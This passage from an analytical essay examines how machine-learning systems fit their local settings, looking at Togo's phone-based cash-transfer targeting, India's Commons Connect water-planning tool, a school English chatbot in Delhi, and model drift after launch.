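Aiken and colleagues report that the phone method made 4 to 21% fewer exclusion errors than geographic targeting across both programmes. From the figures in the table, the reduction was 13 to 21% in the actual rural programme and only 4 to 9% in the national simulation. The phone method still missed more than half of the poorest people. A full registry would have done better, but Togo did not have one and had no time to build one.

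Even the 53% depends on a proxy. Interviewers could not measure a family's consumption over the phone, so the researchers treated a proxy means test as the true measure of poverty, both when they trained the program and when they judged it. The test accounted for about 48% of the variation in consumption. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) illustrates how much such a choice can matter, because its index of household assets picked out only 17 of the 25 areas that a consumption measure selected. A model trained on local data could reproduce the index accurately and still miss the other eight.

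Björkegren and Blumenstock write that the team interviewed tens of thousands of beneficiaries so that the system would reflect the local definition of poverty. But the target Aiken and colleagues describe is a statistical estimate of consumption. It was local mainly in that the data came from Togolese households, which gives villagers less say than letting them decide who counts as poor.

Many people never reached the algorithm. Applicants needed a voter card, a SIM card and access to a phone, and in rural areas 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone. Among people with usable phone records, the algorithm was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men, but that comparison leaves out women without phones. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. A better estimate of poverty would not have closed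 these use gaps. The programme did change local conditions a little to suit its design, by opening mobile money accounts for recipients who had none and sending small teams to publicise the scheme.

Other countries have since adapted the approach. J-PAL, a research network that supported the work in Togo, reports in its summary *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* that a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, shortened the delivery of aid from nine months to three and a half and cut operating costs by 40%. These figures are good evidence of speed, but they do not show whether the money went to the right households.

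### Why researchers leave gaps open

Work like this takes surveys, software engineering and long contact with the people concerned, and universities rarely reward it. Majumdar and colleagues interviewed researchers about 33 projects and added five of their own. Several of the interviewees described pressure to publish many papers with new methods. A doctoral student who works on deployment may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper, while other students publish three a year. One researcher had added unnecessary technical improvements to papers so that reviewers would accept the fieldwork.

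The partner organisations are often just as stretched. Their staff may have no paid time for the project, and volunteers leave soon after learning to use the software. One team gave conservation groups money to hire maintainers for its system, but the groups could not manage it. As in Kerala, people may know about a gap and have their own good reasons for not closing it.

A third way to close the gap, and sometimes the best one, is not to install the system. The same researcher described a senior official who was enthusiastic about AI for protecting wildlife, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and better guns, because the poachers were better armed. No change to the software would have met that need.

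Most interviewees were academics in rich countries, although 15 of the 38 projects were in the Global South. Their accounts are better evidence of why university projects stall than of why companies or governments make the choices they do. The interviews also cannot show how many gaps would remain if universities rewarded this work.

### When local practice is part of the problem

The developers of Commons Connect, a planning tool for rural India, wanted both to fit the tool to what villagers knew and to change how villages made decisions. The tool helps villages plan wells, farm ponds and small dams, which they can fund through a national employment scheme. Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino (2026), in *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools*, studied its pilots through observation, interviews and group discussions with 58 people: 25 villagers, 18 "landscape stewards" (mostly local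 people trained to use the tool) and 15 staff of the organisations behind it.

The tool uses machine learning to map water, crops and soil from satellite and environmental data. A satellite image can show a well but not who may draw water from it, so the stewards visit each settlement and work with the residents to record which households use each well, those households' caste, and whether the well needs repair. Villagers and stewards then use the combined map to draw up proposals for the village council.

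The developers had first noticed that public money was reaching some villages and not others. Planning meetings often did not take place, or powerful families dominated them, and many people from lower castes lived too far away to attend. Taking the discussion to every settlement changed who took part. In one steward's example, the most disadvantaged castes and tribes had two wells and another group of castes had ten. The map led villagers to discuss how to even this out.

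A system that fitted existing practice more closely could have made matters worse. Suppose a council has approved eight of the last ten water requests from the settlement where its leading families live, and two of ten from an outlying one. A program trained on these records to predict approvals will rank the next request from the leading families' settlement first. The prediction will probably be right, but the outlying settlement will stay short of water.

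Commons Connect also leaves the final decision to people. One steward estimated the mismatch between the tool and conditions on the ground at 10 to 20%, and said that in such cases the team follows the villagers. A staff member added that a technical reason was not a valid ground for rejecting a request. This protects knowledge that a satellite cannot supply, but if the map is right about the groundwater, the villagers may dig a dry well.

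Ganapathy and colleagues do not claim that the tool has made villages more equal. They had no results on who eventually got wells, and they heard the views of the most marginalised villagers mainly through staff and stewards. The project reports were available only in English when fieldwork ended in November 2025, and the stewards still needed help to interpret the data. The study is therefore better evidence of how a team can work on the tool and the meetings together than of what villagers gain from it.

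### Common standards, local authority and power

People who advise fitting a system to its setting assume that the setting is worth preserving, but local practice can treat people badly. A family that village leaders ignore gains little from software that respects the leaders' customs, and a common standard set elsewhere may be its best protection. In the Ethiopian city where public servants bypassed the land records system for personal gain, a design that accommodated them would have closed the gap between design and reality without ending the corruption. Machines that fill in their incomplete contracts from local norms would run the same risk. Common standards can also stop a low level of service from becoming the target, as it would if developers retrained a cancer program to recommend only the drugs that poor patients can afford.

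The case for local authority rests partly on local knowledge. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes research in Burkina Faso that compared a proxy means test with selection by the community. At first the test was better at identifying households with low consumption, but within a year the communities' choices were more accurate, partly because villagers gave more weight to the characteristics that predicted future poverty. Outsiders may also protect people against the wrong danger. In rural Togo, Björkegren and Blumenstock found that few people worried about companies or the government seeing their phone data, but many wondered whether their neighbours would find out. A privacy rule based on European concerns could miss this worry about neighbours.

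Another argument for local authority is that people who live with a decision should have a say in it, whether or not that improves accuracy. But "local" can mean a ministry, a village council or a household, and these may want different things. Jordan's rule that only citizens count as household members was a local decision, but the people who made it were not among those it excluded.

Heeks later shifted his attention from who sets the standard to who gains from the system. In 2022 he introduced the concept of adverse digital incorporation, in which a digital system includes disadvantaged people on terms that let more powerful groups take most of the benefit. Ganapathy and colleagues summarise the causes as one group's control of the design, unequal resources, laws and customs that favour one side, one group's dependence on another, and a history of exclusion. People join because they do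 not understand the terms, are compelled to, or have no alternative.

This idea covers cases that the gap model can miss. A delivery driver may have a suitable phone, know how to use the company's app and work exactly as its designers expected. An analyst would find small gaps in technology, skills and processes, yet the company could still set the pay and dismiss the driver for arriving late in heavy traffic. But the causes the idea covers are as broad as the seven dimensions, and it gives no threshold for when unequal terms become unacceptable. A developer also cannot use it to decide what to predict. It is more useful for checking a proposed objective, by asking who benefits, who is harmed by errors and who could refuse to take part.

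These three positions conflict less when they apply to different parts of a system. Commons Connect is roughly divided this way, since its developers fixed one aim in advance, fairer access between castes, and left villagers to decide which wells to build and where. A health service could likewise insist that its tools serve remote patients as well as they serve others, and let each district choose how to measure need. This division does not work when people disagree about who is entitled to be served, as they do over foreign spouses in Jordan. The common standard then conflicts with local authority, and somebody has to choose between them.

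### One school, several goals

People in the same place can also want different things from a system. *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (Shashidhara, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called ChatFriend for six days with 23 pupils at four low-fee private schools in Delhi, and also interviewed six English teachers and five principals.

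Everybody wanted the pupils to speak better English. Most pupils (78%) said speaking it made them nervous, and they liked a partner that did not judge their mistakes. They preferred open conversation, and 65% wanted to use the chatbot at home, where other pupils would not hear them. Teachers and principals wanted practice that followed the curriculum and produced a record of progress. All five principals valued transcripts or summaries for teachers and parents. All six teachers expected this information to help them, though only three were open to using the chatbot for assessment.

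These wishes lead to different objectives. A program that maximises the time pupils spend talking should let many errors pass, because a correction may silence a nervous speaker. One that maximises marks on the school's syllabus should correct the errors and return to the lesson. Either program could suit the classroom's equipment and timetable. The two objectives are awkward to combine, because a pupil who knows a teacher will read the transcript may say less. Shashidhara and colleagues propose sending teachers brief alerts about persistent problems, such as repeated errors of tense, instead of full transcripts. A school could also keep some conversations private, though it would then know less about them.

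Some of the chatbot's faults involved no such dispute. Its developers had told it to speak at an elementary or middle school level, but its English averaged a twelfth-grade reading level and the pupils' averaged second grade. Both pupils and teachers wanted simpler, slower speech. A better model or better instructions could fix that, but no model can settle whether the schools want conversation or assessment.

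Among the 17 pupils who took part on at least five days, the share of conversations in which the pupil asked a question rose from about 36% to 65% by the fifth day. That is encouraging, but the study did not test pupils' spoken English before and after, and a researcher was in the room throughout. The study cannot show which of the two objectives would teach pupils more.

### Gaps that open after launch

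A system that fits its setting at launch can stop fitting it later, sometimes because people respond to the system. If a lender in Kenya favours applicants with many Facebook friends, applicants can add friends without becoming more likely to repay. In an experiment there, Björkegren, Blumenstock and a colleague found that people learned to change how they used their smartphones in response to an algorithm's rules. A version of the algorithm that anticipated these changes performed better. This approach makes a proxy harder to manipulate, but developers still have to predict how people will respond.

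Conditions also change by themselves. In Togo, precision fell by 10 to 14% when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old. A loss of that size in the rural programme would have meant reaching about 40 to 42% of the poorest people instead of 47%. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures would have reached 39%, so the programme would have lost most of its advantage. In Burkina Faso, the communities' choices also became less accurate over time, but more slowly than the test's.

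Updating a model does not necessarily update its objective. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* proposes a method that keeps what earlier data have taught a model:

P(θ | all data so far) ∝ P(all data so far | θ) × P(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the weight it gives to each household characteristic. Each new survey changes those weights without discarding the old evidence. But the definition of poverty remains whatever the surveys measure, even if the government comes to care more about hunger than about low consumption.

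A proxy can become unsuitable when its purpose changes, even if it is used in the same place, as happened in Togo. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial there that compared people who received five monthly payments of roughly $14 with people whose payments came later. Surveys showed small improvements in food security (0.06 standard deviations), mental health (0.07) and people's view of their own economic position (0.04). Estimates based on phone records did not reproduce these results.

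The records could still predict the proxy means test about as well as in earlier research. But such a test relies heavily on lasting features of a household, which a few small payments are unlikely to change. Predicting it is therefore a misspecified objective, since even a perfect prediction could miss an improvement in what people eat. The researchers also trained models on food security and mental health directly, but the predictions were poor because the data lacked enough information about these outcomes.

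Aiken and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a similar model might one day find the people whose consumption had fallen most in a crisis, who are not always the poorest. The trial gives reason to doubt that phone records alone can do this. According to J-PAL, later research in four countries also found that phone records reflect stable wealth better than food security or mental health. A government that reuses the Togo method after a flood may therefore find people who were already poor instead of those who have just lost their crops.

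Majumdar and colleagues quote a researcher who said that the environment never stays the same, "But the software stays the same." An organisation can prepare for such changes by treating the objective as provisional. It can set a date for reviewing the objective as well as the model, and pay somebody to do this, since the people who built the system may have left.

Families cannot plan around a benefit whose rules keep changing, and an agency can use constant change as a reason for secrecy, as Jordan's did. Each revision also gives influential groups another chance to shape the target in their favour. For a few months of emergency payments, Togo's government could reasonably use a formula that few people understood, but Björkegren and Blumenstock consider it essential to explain the criteria to applicants when there is no emergency. A permanent programme should therefore publish each change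 to its objective with the reasons for it, and let the people whom the old version left out object to the new one.
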